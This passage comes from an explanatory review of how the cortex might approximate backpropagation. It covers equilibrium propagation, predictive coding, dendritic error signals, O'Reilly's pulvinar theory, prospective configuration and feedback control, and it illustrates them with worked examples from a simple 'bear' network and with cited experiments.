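Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio reached a similar result in 2017 for a much wider class of systems. Equilibrium propagation applies to anything that settles towards a minimum of an energy, including networks of neurons with two-way connections and even circuits of resistors. The system first settles freely with only its input. It then settles again while a small force, of strength β, pulls the output towards the target. The slope of the output error for each weight is approximately

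(1/β) × [slope of the total energy in the nudged state − slope of the total energy in the free state]

For two neurons with a two-way connection, each of these slopes depends only on the product of their activities, so the gradient for their synapse can be estimated from just those activities in the two states. The estimate gets closer to the exact gradient as β gets smaller.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) applied equilibrium propagation to predictive coding in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. All the network's errors are zero in the free state, so the free term disappears and learning needs only the nudged state. With a squared error, a nudge of strength β moves the hidden units exactly as far as an output variance of 1 + 1/β does. A weak nudge is therefore equivalent to a high output variance, with a nudge of 0.01 corresponding to a variance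 of 101.

A weak nudge still leaves some error in the estimate. Axel Laborieux and colleagues found in 2021 that much of this error cancels if the system settles twice, once nudged towards the target and once away from it. In the bear's network with β = 0.01, the change in the smell weight should be zero, but a single nudge gives an estimate that is off by about 0.0095. Averaging the estimates from the two opposite nudges cuts the error to about 0.0005. The second nudge would be harder for a brain, which would have to hold on to one settled state while producing the other, and push its own output towards the wrong answer.

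### Is the condition natural, and what does it cost?

A weak nudge would give neurons only a small error signal. At a variance of 100, the bear's hidden unit moves from 1 to 0.99. For a neuron firing 20 times a second, the same 1% change is 0.2 spikes a second, many times smaller than the random variation in cortical firing. Whittington and Bogacz concede that learning from such small error signals is less biologically plausible.

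The condition can also make a network worse at predicting input from output. Whittington and Bogacz describe a network in which two sets of sensory data, such as the shapes of letters and their sounds, enter at the bottom of the hierarchy and share a higher level, so the network can infer either from the other. When they set the variances so that learning matched backpropagation, the network was the most accurate at predicting output from input but did poorly in the reverse direction. With equal variances, it was only slightly worse than the best method in each direction. An animal that needs its associations to work both ways might do better if its learning did not match backpropagation.

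*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) extends the approximation from simple layered networks to almost any network architecture by holding the predictions at their forward-pass values while the errors settle. In the bear's network, the sound's error then stays at −1 and the hidden unit's error settles at exactly −1, as in backpropagation. However, the network has to store the forward-pass values throughout, and the need to store activity was one of the original complaints about backpropagation.

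In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023), Zahid, Guo and Fountas made the most detailed case against the equivalence. They proved that the variants of predictive coding then available take longer than backpropagation on the same problem. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* estimates that each step of settling takes about as much computation as a backward pass. The 20 steps that Whittington and Bogacz used would therefore bring the total to about 41 forward passes, nearly 14 times the computation of backpropagation.

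Defenders reply that this way of counting suits a computer that does one thing at a time. In a brain, every neuron responds to its own inputs at once, so a step of settling takes the same time however large the network is. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues that predictive coding is faster than backpropagation if engineers build it into the hardware instead of simulating it. Zahid and colleagues did allow for parallel computation in their bounds, so the reply does not refute those bounds. But predictive coding could be fast enough for a brain without being faster than a graphics processor, as long as settling finishes while the stimulus and the feedback are both still present. Nobody can tell from counts of operations whether it does.

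Zahid and colleagues also doubt that predictive coding is more local than its rivals. Errors travelling back to a hidden unit need the same weights as predictions travelling forwards, which is the weight transport problem again. In Whittington and Bogacz's partial answer, the forward and return connections change by the same amount at each update, as in the Kolen-Pollack rule, but without that rule's decay they stay equal only if they start equal. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* notes that backpropagation itself becomes local if errors return through feedback connections, though this requires the same symmetry. A local weight update is therefore not much of an advantage without an explanation of how the return weights come to match the forward ones.

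Their last complaint concerns the direction of the hierarchy. In the original theory of perception, higher areas predict what lower areas sense. This fits the anatomy fairly well, since descending connections tend to modulate activity and ascending ones tend to drive it. Whittington and Bogacz reversed the hierarchy to match backpropagation, so the anatomical support doesn't automatically carry over to their network. They suggest that it represents only the path from the associative areas to the sense that receives the answer, such as hearing when a child learns what sound a letter makes. They also expected that a network with the original hierarchy would learn from a teacher too, but the results so far are poor. Zahid and colleagues report that such networks, trained to classify and generate MNIST digits, never got more than 80% of the test digits right.

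### How deep these networks can now be

Until recently, predictive coding failed the same test as feedback alignment. It worked on small networks and easy images but got worse with depth. This is partly because an error shrinks as it moves back from the output during settling. In a chain of units with weights of 1, where each step of settling moves an activity by a tenth of the pull on it, the first trace of an output error to arrive ten layers back is 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of its original size. Computers usually store activities to about seven significant digits, so a change that small is lost to rounding when added to an activity near 1.

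Researchers addressed the problem in several ways in 2025. Goemaere and colleagues rewrote the settling process to track errors directly instead of activities, which gives the same solution more than a hundred times faster. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) compared several remedies. In shallow networks, all of them matched or nearly matched backpropagation. In deeper ones, standard predictive coding did badly, and only a combination of changes to both the settling and the weight updates caught up with backpropagation, in networks of ten layers. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the energy so that activity stays stable with depth, and trained networks of up to 128 layers. Those networks had shortcut connections between layers and learned only simple classification tasks, so they show that depth alone is no longer an obstacle,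 but harder tasks remain untested.

Kerjan and colleagues took on a difficult task, training a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet photographs with nudges in both directions. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses on 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Error rates that count only the best guess, such as those of Bartunov and colleagues, are much higher and can't be compared with these. As far as Kerjan and colleagues know, no one had trained a predictive coding network, or used equilibrium propagation, at this scale before.

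The result removes the strongest empirical objection to this family of models, that they didn't scale. It is weaker evidence about the brain. The update approaches backpropagation's as the nudge shrinks to zero, so a network close to that limit should perform almost as well, and the only surprise is how little harm imperfect settling and finite nudges do. The network also shares weights across the image, sends its errors back through the forward weights, and runs as a simulation on graphics processors. Kerjan and colleagues leave open whether any physical system could carry out the settling efficiently.

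### Dendrites as a place for the error

Predictive coding needs error nodes, and if these are separate neurons, each hidden neuron needs a partner. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* raises two difficulties. The first is that, as of 2017, there was no evidence of such pairing in the cortex. The second is that a neuron that signals errors by departing from a baseline firing rate becomes less reliable as learning proceeds. Once the errors are small, random variation in its firing can flip the sign of the error signal and weaken a synapse that should be strengthened.

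The shape of pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, suggests an alternative. Forward sensory input arrives mostly on their basal dendrites, the branches near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives mostly on the apical dendrites, a tuft at the far end of a long shaft. The tuft is electrically so remote that input there has little effect on the cell body unless it triggers a plateau potential, a prolonged rise in voltage that can make the cell fire a burst of spikes. A single neuron can therefore keep the forward signal and the feedback separate.

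von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, a review of such models, argue that dendrites are necessary for powerful local learning without separate phases. Chemical signals such as dopamine spread slowly and widely, so they cannot give each neuron an error of its own on the timescale of neural activity, and the natural place to keep one is inside the neuron. The reasoning makes dendrites a good candidate, but "necessary" is too strong so long as error neurons remain possible. The review itself opens with a warning that a biological feature may be a by-product of something else, and that its presence doesn't prove what it is for.

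The model in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* has 784 spiking inputs, 500 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Each hidden neuron has a basal compartment, an apical compartment and a cell body. Training alternates between two phases:

- In the forward phase the network sees a digit. The model averages each hidden neuron's apical voltage over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds and turns it into a plateau potential, which is a single number.
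- In the target phase the digit stays on while an extra current pushes the output neurons towards the right answer. The feedback changes, and the model computes a second plateau potential.

The difference between the neuron's two plateau potentials is its error signal, which determines how its basal synapses change. The feedback weights are random and fixed, so this is feedback alignment in which the error has a specific location in the cell. The network classified digits better than one without a hidden layer, which shows that credit was reaching the hidden neurons. The model's weak points are its alternating phases and the current that represents the right answer. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a teaching signal.

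In 2018 João Sacramento and colleagues proposed a model that works without the phases. Inhibitory neurons beside each pyramidal cell learn to cancel the feedback that arrives in its apical dendrite. If the feedback is normally 0.8, for example, the inhibition settles at −0.8 and the two sum to zero. If a teaching signal then changes activity higher up and the feedback falls to 0.6, the −0.2 left in the dendrite is the error. This error appears as soon as the feedback differs from what the inhibition has learned to cancel, so nothing has to store an earlier value.

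In 2021, Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed a different idea, based on the bursts that apical input causes. In their model, a synapse strengthens when the receiving neuron fires a burst and weakens when it fires a single spike, by amounts that depend on how often the neuron has burst recently. Feedback to the apical dendrite raises or lowers the proportion of firing events that are bursts. This proportion carries the error, while the overall rate of events, whether single spikes or bursts, carries the forward signal. Both signals can travel along the same axon to synapses that respond to them differently.

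Galloni and colleagues combine many of the biological restrictions in one network. Its excitatory and inhibitory neurons are separate populations, and no synapse can switch between excitatory and inhibitory. Neurons send signals up and down all the time, and the connections in the two directions have different weights. As in Sacramento's model, inhibition learns to cancel the feedback to the dendrites. The remaining feedback sets the direction and size of the changes in the neuron's forward synapses, and it also raises or lowers the neuron's firing. The altered firing passes to the layer below through the feedback connections, so the error spreads through activity, much as in the 2020 proposal.

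They removed or froze parts of the model to see which ones it needed. A purely Hebbian version without the top-down signal classified poorly, and its neurons each learned to respond to something like the average image of a digit. Freezing the inhibitory connections onto the cell bodies at random values changed little. When they froze the connections feeding the interneurons that inhibit the dendrites, the cancelling failed, the weight changes no longer pointed along the gradient, and accuracy dropped. Experimenters could therefore check whether dendrite-targeting interneurons learn, as the model requires. The full model still worked when the forward and feedback weights started out independent and each learned separately. However, the test was again handwritten digits, and the network still settled on the image before the teaching signal arrived.

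How much the dendrites themselves contribute is the question behind Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*. They derived the exact gradient for a neuron with branching dendrites and found that it splits into two parts:

slope for a synapse = (quantities available at the synapse) × (error of its branch)

The branch's error is the error at the cell body multiplied by the gains along the path between them. If voltage passes along two successive stretches of dendrite with gains of 0.5 and 0.8, the branch's error is 0.4 times the error at the cell body. Everything else needed, including the sending neuron's activity and the local voltage, is already at the synapse.

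Safaai and colleagues then asked how well learning works when the branches receive only a crude version of that error. In their main setup, the network reused the last layer's error where layer sizes allowed and otherwise broadcast one averaged number to all branches. Accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points below backpropagation on MNIST and two similar tasks. When each neuron received its own error, shared by all its branches, a simpler rule came close to backpropagation. An early sign that a certain kind of inhibition improved the match disappeared when they repeated the test with five new networks. The detailed wiring within a neuron matters less here than whether the neuron receives a good error signal of its own, which dendrites can receive but don't create.

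### O'Reilly's account of the neocortex

O'Reilly has made the most confident recent claim that the cortex approximates backpropagation. He sets three criteria for a theory of how the neocortex learns. It must approximate a general learning algorithm that we know can scale to human-level intelligence, run on known circuits of the cortex and connected structures, and explain the chemistry by which synapses carry out the learning. He argues that only his own theory meets all three.

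In that theory, the error is a difference in activity over time. The same neurons represent a prediction and, a moment later, the outcome. When the outcome arrives, activity changes in the area it reaches, and two-way excitatory connections pass the change on to other areas. Every neuron's later activity minus its earlier activity then approximates its error, so no neuron has to represent errors separately. O'Reilly published the derivation in 1996, in an algorithm called GeneRec.

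Both the prediction and the outcome reach the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus (a relay structure deep in the brain) that exchanges signals with the visual cortex. Pulvinar cells receive many ordinary inputs from layer 6 of higher cortical areas, which on this account supply the prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs, which supply the outcome, from layer 5 cells in lower areas. These layer 5 cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise quiet. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex, first the prediction and then the outcome, in a cycle of about 200 milliseconds.

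A synapse could compute the difference by subtracting a slow average of recent activity from a fast one. Suppose the fast average covers the last 100 milliseconds and the slow one the last 200. If firing rises from 25 to 50 spikes a second halfway through those 200 milliseconds, the fast average is 50 and the slow one 37.5, so the difference is +12.5 and the synapse strengthens. If firing falls from 50 to 25, the difference is −12.5 and the synapse weakens. If firing is steady, the difference is zero, whatever the firing rate. O'Reilly assigns the two averages to two enzymes that the same calcium signal activates: CaMKII, which promotes strengthening, and DAPK1, which promotes weakening.

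Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this pattern on pairs of neurons in brain tissue outside the animal. They drove both neurons at 25 or 50 spikes a second for 100 milliseconds, then at 25 or 50 for another 100, and repeated the sequence ten times. Synapses strengthened when the rate rose and weakened when it fell. Neither steady rate produced a net change. A simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening at a steady 50, because activity is highest there, and the same change for the rising and falling sequences, because they contain the same number of spikes.

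The experiment is good evidence that some cortical-type synapses respond to changes in activity in the way that learning from activity differences requires. The anatomy of the pulvinar and the competition between the two enzymes are also well documented. The interpretation of these facts is less secure. The layer 6 inputs may carry a prediction and the bursts an outcome, but this is a hypothesis. The chemical step depends on CaMKII averaging over a shorter time than DAPK1, which O'Reilly states as a condition. Stimulation imposed the rising and falling rates in the dish, whereas in a living animal feedback would have to produce them in the right neurons.

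His first criterion is also harder to meet than he suggests. Exact backpropagation has scaled, but the theory relies on that record to support an approximation. O'Reilly's own simulations use spiking neurons and have learned a range of tasks modelled on human cognition, but at nothing like the scale he appeals to. How good the approximation is depends on how the outcome enters the network. Kerjan and colleagues trace clamping, the method of fixing the output at or towards its target, to O'Reilly's 1996 paper. They note that its updates don't generally follow the gradient of any error, even when the push is small. In their experiments, clamping did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images. A burst strong enough to replace the prediction with the outcome is more like clamping than a weak nudge. The two-way connections also have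 to match, at least roughly, because the change that reaches a hidden neuron is the change at the output times the strength of the return connection.

O'Reilly objects in turn to models with explicit error signals because they need separate populations of neurons for activity and error, with separate pathways between layers. He finds no significant evidence that the cortex keeps such populations apart. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes a trade-off in which models with explicit errors need a more complicated architecture but not the control signals that other models require. In O'Reilly's theory, the thalamic bursts are the control signal, and they must be synchronized across the cortex.

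The two camps also disagree about plateau potentials, dendritic events that can change synapses within a few repetitions. Galloni and colleagues take them as evidence for a dendritic teaching signal throughout the network. O'Reilly thinks they are part of a fast and partly temporary kind of learning, which output neurons use to extract useful signals from representations built by the slower, error-driven process. He grants that choosing between the proposed circuits will take much more experimental work. On all of these accounts, the cortex would change its synapses in roughly the direction of the gradient, but the accounts differ on where in the tissue the error would be found.

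## Settling activity before changing synapses

In most of the models above, activity has to change before the synapses do, and the modellers tried to keep that change small so that the synaptic update stayed close to the gradient. Song, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity* that this suppresses the most useful part of the process. They propose that when a prediction fails, the cortex first finds the pattern of activity that would have predicted the outcome, and only then changes its synapses to make that pattern more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration, because the activity settles on what the network should produce once it has learned. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and activity changes as a result when the input next appears.

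The proposal needs no new circuit, since a predictive coding network behaves this way whenever its outputs are set fully to their observed values. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* supports this reading by showing that the strict form of predictive coding learns without matching backpropagation accurately, and that the formal derivations of predictive coding do not yield the fixed predictions that the match requires.

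### The bear's network after settling

Song and colleagues describe the network as a machine of posts, rods and springs. Each neuron is a node that slides up and down a post, and its height represents its activity. Rods between the posts set each node's predicted height. A spring connects the node to that height, so a stretched spring represents a prediction error. When an outcome arrives, the input and output nodes are pinned and the others slide until the springs store as little energy as possible. The rods then tilt slightly, which further reduces the energy in the springs.

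In the bear's network, as before, the hidden node slides from 1 down to 2/3, which leaves errors of −1/3 at the hidden unit, −2/3 at the sound and +1/3 at the smell. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weights then change as follows:

- *w* changes by 0.3 × (−1/3) × 1 = −0.100
- *a* (to the sound) changes by 0.3 × (−2/3) × 2/3 = −0.133
- *b* (to the smell) changes by 0.3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = +0.067

When the bear next sees the river, the hidden unit has activity 0.9. The sound output is 0.9 × 0.867 = 0.78 and the smell output is 0.9 × 1.067 = 0.96.

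Backpropagation at the same rate moved the sound much further, to 0.49, so comparing the two methods at equal rates would be unfair. The table also includes backpropagation at a lower rate, chosen so that the sound also ends at 0.78.

| Method | *w* | *a* | *b* | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backpropagation, rate 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
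| Backpropagation, rate 0.117 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Settling first, rate 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

For the same progress in correcting the sound prediction, backpropagation lowers the smell prediction by 0.12 and settling lowers it by 0.04. The difference comes from *b*. Backpropagation leaves *b* unchanged because the bear's original smell prediction was right. Settling first lowers the hidden unit's activity, which would make the smell prediction too weak. This produces a positive error at the smell, so *b* increases and compensates for a fall in *w* that has not happened yet.

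Repeating the experience shows the same pattern. Even at a rate of 0.1, backpropagation takes the smell down to about 0.79 before it recovers. With settling at a rate of 0.3, the smell never drops below 0.92. The hidden unit ends up at about 0.75, so its first settled value of 0.67 was a fair forecast of its final value.

Settling protects what the present experience confirms, but it may not protect other memories. In the example, it spares the smell because the bear smelled salmon, which fixed the smell node at 1. If the bear had a cold and could not tell whether there was a smell, the smell node would be free to change. The hidden unit would then settle at 0.5, no positive error would appear, and after one update the sound would be 0.79 and the smell 0.85. Backpropagation, tuned to give the same sound value, would leave the smell at 0.89. Song and colleagues expect the brain to use other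 mechanisms alongside settling to protect separate memories from one another.

### Why interference shrinks

To measure interference, Song and colleagues use target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction from the current output to the target and the direction in which learning moves the output. A value of 1 means that learning moves the output straight toward the target. For very small learning steps in the bear's network, the output moves 27° off that direction with backpropagation and 8° off with settling. In a network without a hidden layer, alignment is always 1. In randomly generated linear networks of up to 25 layers, alignment dropped with depth for backpropagation and stayed much higher for settled learning.

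Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out the reason for linear networks. The output errors after settling are

settled errors = S⁻¹ × (target − prediction)

where *S* is a table that records how strongly the outputs depend on shared hidden units. The bear's two outputs share one hidden unit, so *S* has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Backpropagation starts from the raw errors, −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell. Multiplying by S⁻¹ turns them into −2/3 and +1/3, which are the values that the springs found. The shared weights bend the effect of any update away from the target, and S⁻¹ bends the errors the other way in advance.

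The cancellation is exact when the product of forward activity and settled activity, summed over a layer's units, is the same for every layer. The bear's network does not meet this condition, because the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the input and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for the hidden unit. Oliviers and colleagues prove that giving the layers suitably different learning rates makes the cancellation exact for any single example. Here the output weights would have to learn 1.5 times as fast as *w*. One update then gives 0.72 for the sound and 0.99 for the smell, and smaller steps leave the smell almost unchanged.

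They expect the largest advantage over backpropagation in networks that are deep, have narrow layers or have already trained on something else, because the weights distort the updates most in these networks. Their tests on linear networks supported this, and they report similar gains in sample efficiency on three photograph datasets. But with a common software library's default starting weights, activity fades from layer to layer, and the alignment of settled learning fell markedly with depth.

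Natural gradient descent, an older method, also achieves perfect alignment. It corrects the gradient for the way weights interact, but it requires so much computation that most large-scale training does not use it. On this analysis, a settling circuit gets part of the same correction from its own dynamics.

### Learning tasks modelled on an animal's life

Song and colleagues then compared settled learning with backpropagation under conditions closer to those an animal faces than to those in a data centre. Most tests used FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten categories, and networks with only 32 neurons in each hidden layer. They chose small networks because very large ones get more than 95% of these images right whatever the learning rule, which would hide any difference between the rules. The team searched for the best learning rate separately for each rule and repeated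 most experiments ten times.

- **One experience at a time.** Engineers usually average the updates from many examples before they change any weight, but an animal has to learn from each event as it comes. Settled learning depended less on averaging, and it learned faster and reached a lower error when the weights changed after every image.
- **Few examples.** Settled learning made fewer errors when each category had only a small number of training images. A 15-layer network that saw 60 images per category also improved faster with settling.
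- **Two tasks in alternation.** The network trained for four updates on five kinds of clothing, then four on the other five, and so on for 84 updates, with the same five output neurons serving both tasks. Settling preserved more of the task that was out of use and relearned the current one better.
- **A changing world.** Every 64 passes through the data, the experimenters shuffled the meaning of five of the ten outputs, and they kept this up for 3,000 passes. The gap between the two rules was particularly large here.
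- **Learning from reward.** On three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, networks that learned to predict the reward of each action collected more reward with settling. Prediction of this kind is sensitive to erratic weight changes, since the network's own estimates form part of its targets.

These results leave open whether backpropagation can work well under the conditions in which animals learn. The networks were tiny by current standards, and most of the comparisons left out several methods engineers use to steady noisy updates.

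The test on the hardest images also departs from the principle it supports, that activity should settle before weights change. Song and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and updated the weights at each of 16 settling steps to save time. To keep the comparison fair, they also updated the weights 16 times per batch when training with backpropagation. Their method outperformed backpropagation, but it was a hybrid in which the weights changed while the activity was still settling.

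### Fits to people and rats

An algorithm that learns well might still not describe how the brain learns, so Song and colleagues also simulated three published experiments in which subjects learned about something that the trial had not shown them.

The clearest case is an experiment on movement by Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021). Participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, one way (+) on a blue background and the other way (−) on a red one. After a run of trials without any force, the experimenters inserted a single test trial and measured how much participants' compensation on a blue background changed from just before it to just after it. A test trial that paired red with the + force contained no blue, yet it changed compensation on blue more than a trial that paired blue with the − force did.

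The simulated network had two inputs for the colours, two hidden neurons representing belief in the "blue" or the "red" context, and two outputs for the forces. Under backpropagation, the blue hidden neuron stays at zero on a red trial. A weight changes in proportion to the activity of its sending neuron, so the weights on connections leaving the blue neuron cannot change. With settling, the observed force also affects the hidden neurons. If training has set the weight from the blue neuron to the + output at 1, then a + force on a red background raises the blue neuron from 0 to 0.5, halfway between the value predicted from the colour and the value implied by the force, and the connection can strengthen. The simulation followed the original schedule for 24 participants and reproduced the human pattern with settling but not with backpropagation. Larger networks without the hand-built structure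 gave the same result.

Experimenters gave rats electric shocks together with a noise and a light, so that both came to predict the shock. One group then saw the light alone until their fear of it faded. Afterwards, these rats froze more often at the noise than rats that had not seen the light alone. The Rescorla-Wagner model, the standard account of conditioning, cannot produce this effect because it only changes the strength of stimuli that are present.

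A simplified network shows how settling produces this effect. Each stimulus drives its own hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron supplies half of the expected shock. When the light comes on alone and no shock follows, the error at the output is negative. During settling, this error pushes the activity of the noise's hidden neuron, which would otherwise be silent, down to −0.17. The change in that neuron's connection to fear is the error times the activity. Both are negative, so the connection grows. By the time the light no longer predicts a shock, fear of the noise has risen from 0.5 to about 0.55, whereas backpropagation would have left it unchanged.

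In the last experiment, by Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2006), sixteen people chose between two options while in a brain scanner. One option paid off more often, and which one it was changed from time to time. The researchers measured a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex that tracks how much reward a person expects. After a loss, the signal dropped if the person chose the same option again and rose if they switched, as though losing on one option had made the other look better.

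Song and colleagues used a network with one hidden neuron, whose sign represents which option is currently good. A losing trial drives this neuron negative before any weights change. Its outgoing weights then strengthen, because the loss is consistent with the neuron's new sign. Under backpropagation, the neuron keeps its old sign while the weights change, so the same weights weaken. After enough trials, the network that settles first has strong connections between its hidden neuron and both options, and one losing trial is enough to flip the neuron's sign.

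### How much the fits prove

These fits strengthen the case for the theory by showing that a simple circuit can do what researchers had previously explained with abstract Bayesian models, which calculate the probability of each hidden cause without specifying any neurons. But all three experiments came before the simulations, so none of them tested a prediction the theory had made in advance.

Each fit also uses little data. For the movement experiment, the team tried 75 combinations of starting weights and learning rates, added a scaling factor, and compared the result with four averages. For the choice experiment, they tried nine combinations and fitted a scale and an offset, again to four averages. A scale and an offset alone can match two of those four. Backpropagation's failure is more informative, because it had the same freedom to fit the data and no learning rate can help a rule that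 multiplies by zero.

Even that failure applies only to a network whose activity depends on the current input alone, so that an outcome can affect later trials only by changing the weights. Backpropagation can also train a network with recurrent connections, which could carry the outcome of one trial forward in its activity and use it to work out the context on the next. So the experiments are strong evidence that outcomes change people's beliefs about hidden causes, but much weaker evidence about how synapses change afterwards.

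Song and colleagues also cite recordings in which an unexpected reward, such as a drop of juice, quickly changes activity in several cortical areas, as settling would require. But the previous section's models in which feedback alters activity also predict this change. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter would need cases in which settled activity and the gradient would change the same synapse in different directions, as with the connection to the smell of salmon.

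### Still a way of reducing the error

In a linear network, the update made after settling is still a gradient step, but it reduces the energy left at that point instead of the output error. For the bear, that energy is 1/3, while the output error is 0.5. One such update at a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the output error from 0.5 to about 0.31. Backpropagation at the same rate lowers it to 0.17, but makes the prediction of the smell worse.

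Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning*, relate settling to a method called implicit gradient descent:

ordinary: new weight = old weight − rate × (slope at the old weight)

implicit: new weight = old weight − rate × (slope at the new weight)

The implicit version has a solution even though the new weight appears on both sides of the equation. For example, if a single weight of 1 has an error of half its square, the slope equals the weight. With a rate of 0.5, the ordinary step moves the weight to 0.5 and the implicit step moves it to 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. With a rate of 3, the ordinary step overshoots to −2, where the error is larger than at the start, while the implicit step moves the weight to 0.25. The implicit step best balances lowering the error against keeping the change in the weights small.

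Settling comes close to this because the activity first moves roughly to where the new weights will put it, and the update then uses that activity. Alonso and colleagues prove that the two are identical when the network learns from one example at a time, the energy function weights the layers in a particular way, and each layer scales its step size to the activity of the neurons that feed into it. Ordinary predictive coding only approximates those settings, and the approximation gets worse as more examples go into each update.

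Their experiments on CIFAR-10, which used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, show where this helps. Adam, in the table, is a widely used method that adjusts the step for each weight based on its past slopes.

| Rule | One image per update, one pass | 64 images per update, about 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Settled learning | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| Backpropagation with Adam | 42.1% | 56.5% |
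| Settled learning with Adam | 40.7% | 54.1% |

Settled learning beats plain backpropagation by seven points when the network updates after each image, but loses by ten when it updates after every 64. Using Adam with backpropagation closes most of the seven-point gap, although a synapse would have to keep a running record of its own gradients to use Adam. The advantage therefore looks real for animals, which cannot average over 64 experiences before learning anything, but it looks like a poor guide to how large AI systems should train.

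Settling activity first also made learning more stable at high learning rates. At a rate of 0.1, plain backpropagation scored below 12%, while settled learning scored 36.3%. A variant built to match the implicit method scored between 33% and 38% at every rate from 0.01 to 100. A rate of 100 is less extreme than it sounds, because in that variant the rate controls only how far the outputs move towards their targets. Alonso and colleagues suggest that this tolerance would benefit a brain, where chemical signals can quickly alter how fast synapses change.

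Innocenti, Singh and Buckley (2023) reach a related result by a different approach in *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method*. A trust-region method approximates the error near the current point and takes the best step within the area where that approximation is reliable. Settling approximately solves such a problem for the activities, using both the slope and the curvature of the error. The resulting weight update falls between the ordinary gradient and the trust-region step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) presents a later version of the theory and more cautiously describes predictive coding as an approximate trust-region method.

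Settling first helps a network escape saddle points faster. These are places where the slope is almost zero although the error is still high. In a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with both weights at 0.1 and a target of 1, backpropagation changes each weight by 0.099 times the learning rate. Settling first raises the hidden unit from 0.1 to 0.198, so the outgoing weight changes by 0.194 times the rate, almost twice as much, while the incoming weight changes by about the same as before. Innocenti and colleagues proved that settled learning leaves this saddle faster, and found the same in chains of up to ten layers with linear or S-shaped responses. They found no significant gain with rectified units, which respond in proportion to positive input and not at all to negative input, because these units lack the symmetry that creates such saddles. Close to a solution, settled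 learning was slower.

A cortex that learned this way would therefore not be running backpropagation, but each synapse would still change in a direction that depends on its own part in the error. The cortex would also arrive at answers that gradient descent could have reached, because the output error is flat wherever the energy of a predictive coding network is flat, according to a proof cited by Innocenti and colleagues. Several of these analyses share authors with the original proposal (Millidge worked on the implicit-gradient result and Bogacz on the account of interference), so the theory has had less independent testing than the number of papers suggests.

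### Learning so that less control is needed

Another family of models reaches similar updates from control engineering. In deep feedback control, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues developed, a controller compares the output with its target and sends a corrective signal to every layer until the output gets there:

rate of change of activity = − activity + input from the layer before + control signal

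The control signal is the output error times a gain, and feedback connections deliver it to each neuron. Each synapse then changes according to the sending neuron's activity times the difference between the receiving neuron's activity under control and the activity its ordinary input alone would have produced. As the synapses learn, the ordinary input produces more of the controlled activity, and the control signal shrinks.

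*The least-control principle for local learning at equilibrium* (2022) generalizes this. Among the states that solve the task, the network finds the one that takes the least control to reach, then changes its weights to reduce that control further. The weight changes follow a gradient, and the resulting rule is local and Hebbian. In the bear's network, the pushes that hold the sound at 0 and the smell at 1 are the same three numbers as the settled errors. Half the sum of their squares is the energy of the springs, and no other set of pushes that holds those values has a smaller sum.

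Predictive coding computes errors in every layer and passes them between neighbouring layers, whereas deep feedback control computes a single error at the output and distributes it over long-range connections. The cortex has pathways suited to both. Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026) compared the two directly in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics*. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the activities follow identical paths. With two hidden layers, they reach the same final state by different paths, and predictive coding is more heavily damped. In eight-layer networks, the settled activities differed measurably, and the gap grew with the distance between the target and the current output. Approaching the target in a series of small steps reduced the gap. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, networks trained with feedback control performed comparably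 to predictive coding networks trained with the same steps.

Deep feedback control can work with a wide range of fixed feedback weights, which would remove the weight transport problem. The version that Fayyazi and colleagues match to predictive coding still has the problem, because its feedback weights are products of the forward weights. A brain could have either flexible feedback or a close match to predictive coding, but these results don't yet show that it could have both.

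### The price of settling

All of these gains depend on activity that has had time to settle. Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, count the matrix multiplications that a computer must do one after another, on the assumption that all layers can work in parallel:

predictive coding: 2 × (number of settling steps)

backpropagation: 2 × (number of layers) − 1

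Modellers typically use about five settling steps per layer, so a ten-layer network needs 100 multiplications for each update, against 19 for backpropagation. They usually start from the forward pass, which places the whole error at the output, so the error needs at least one step per layer to reach the first weights. Even with that minimum number of steps, a ten-layer network needs about 30 multiplications.

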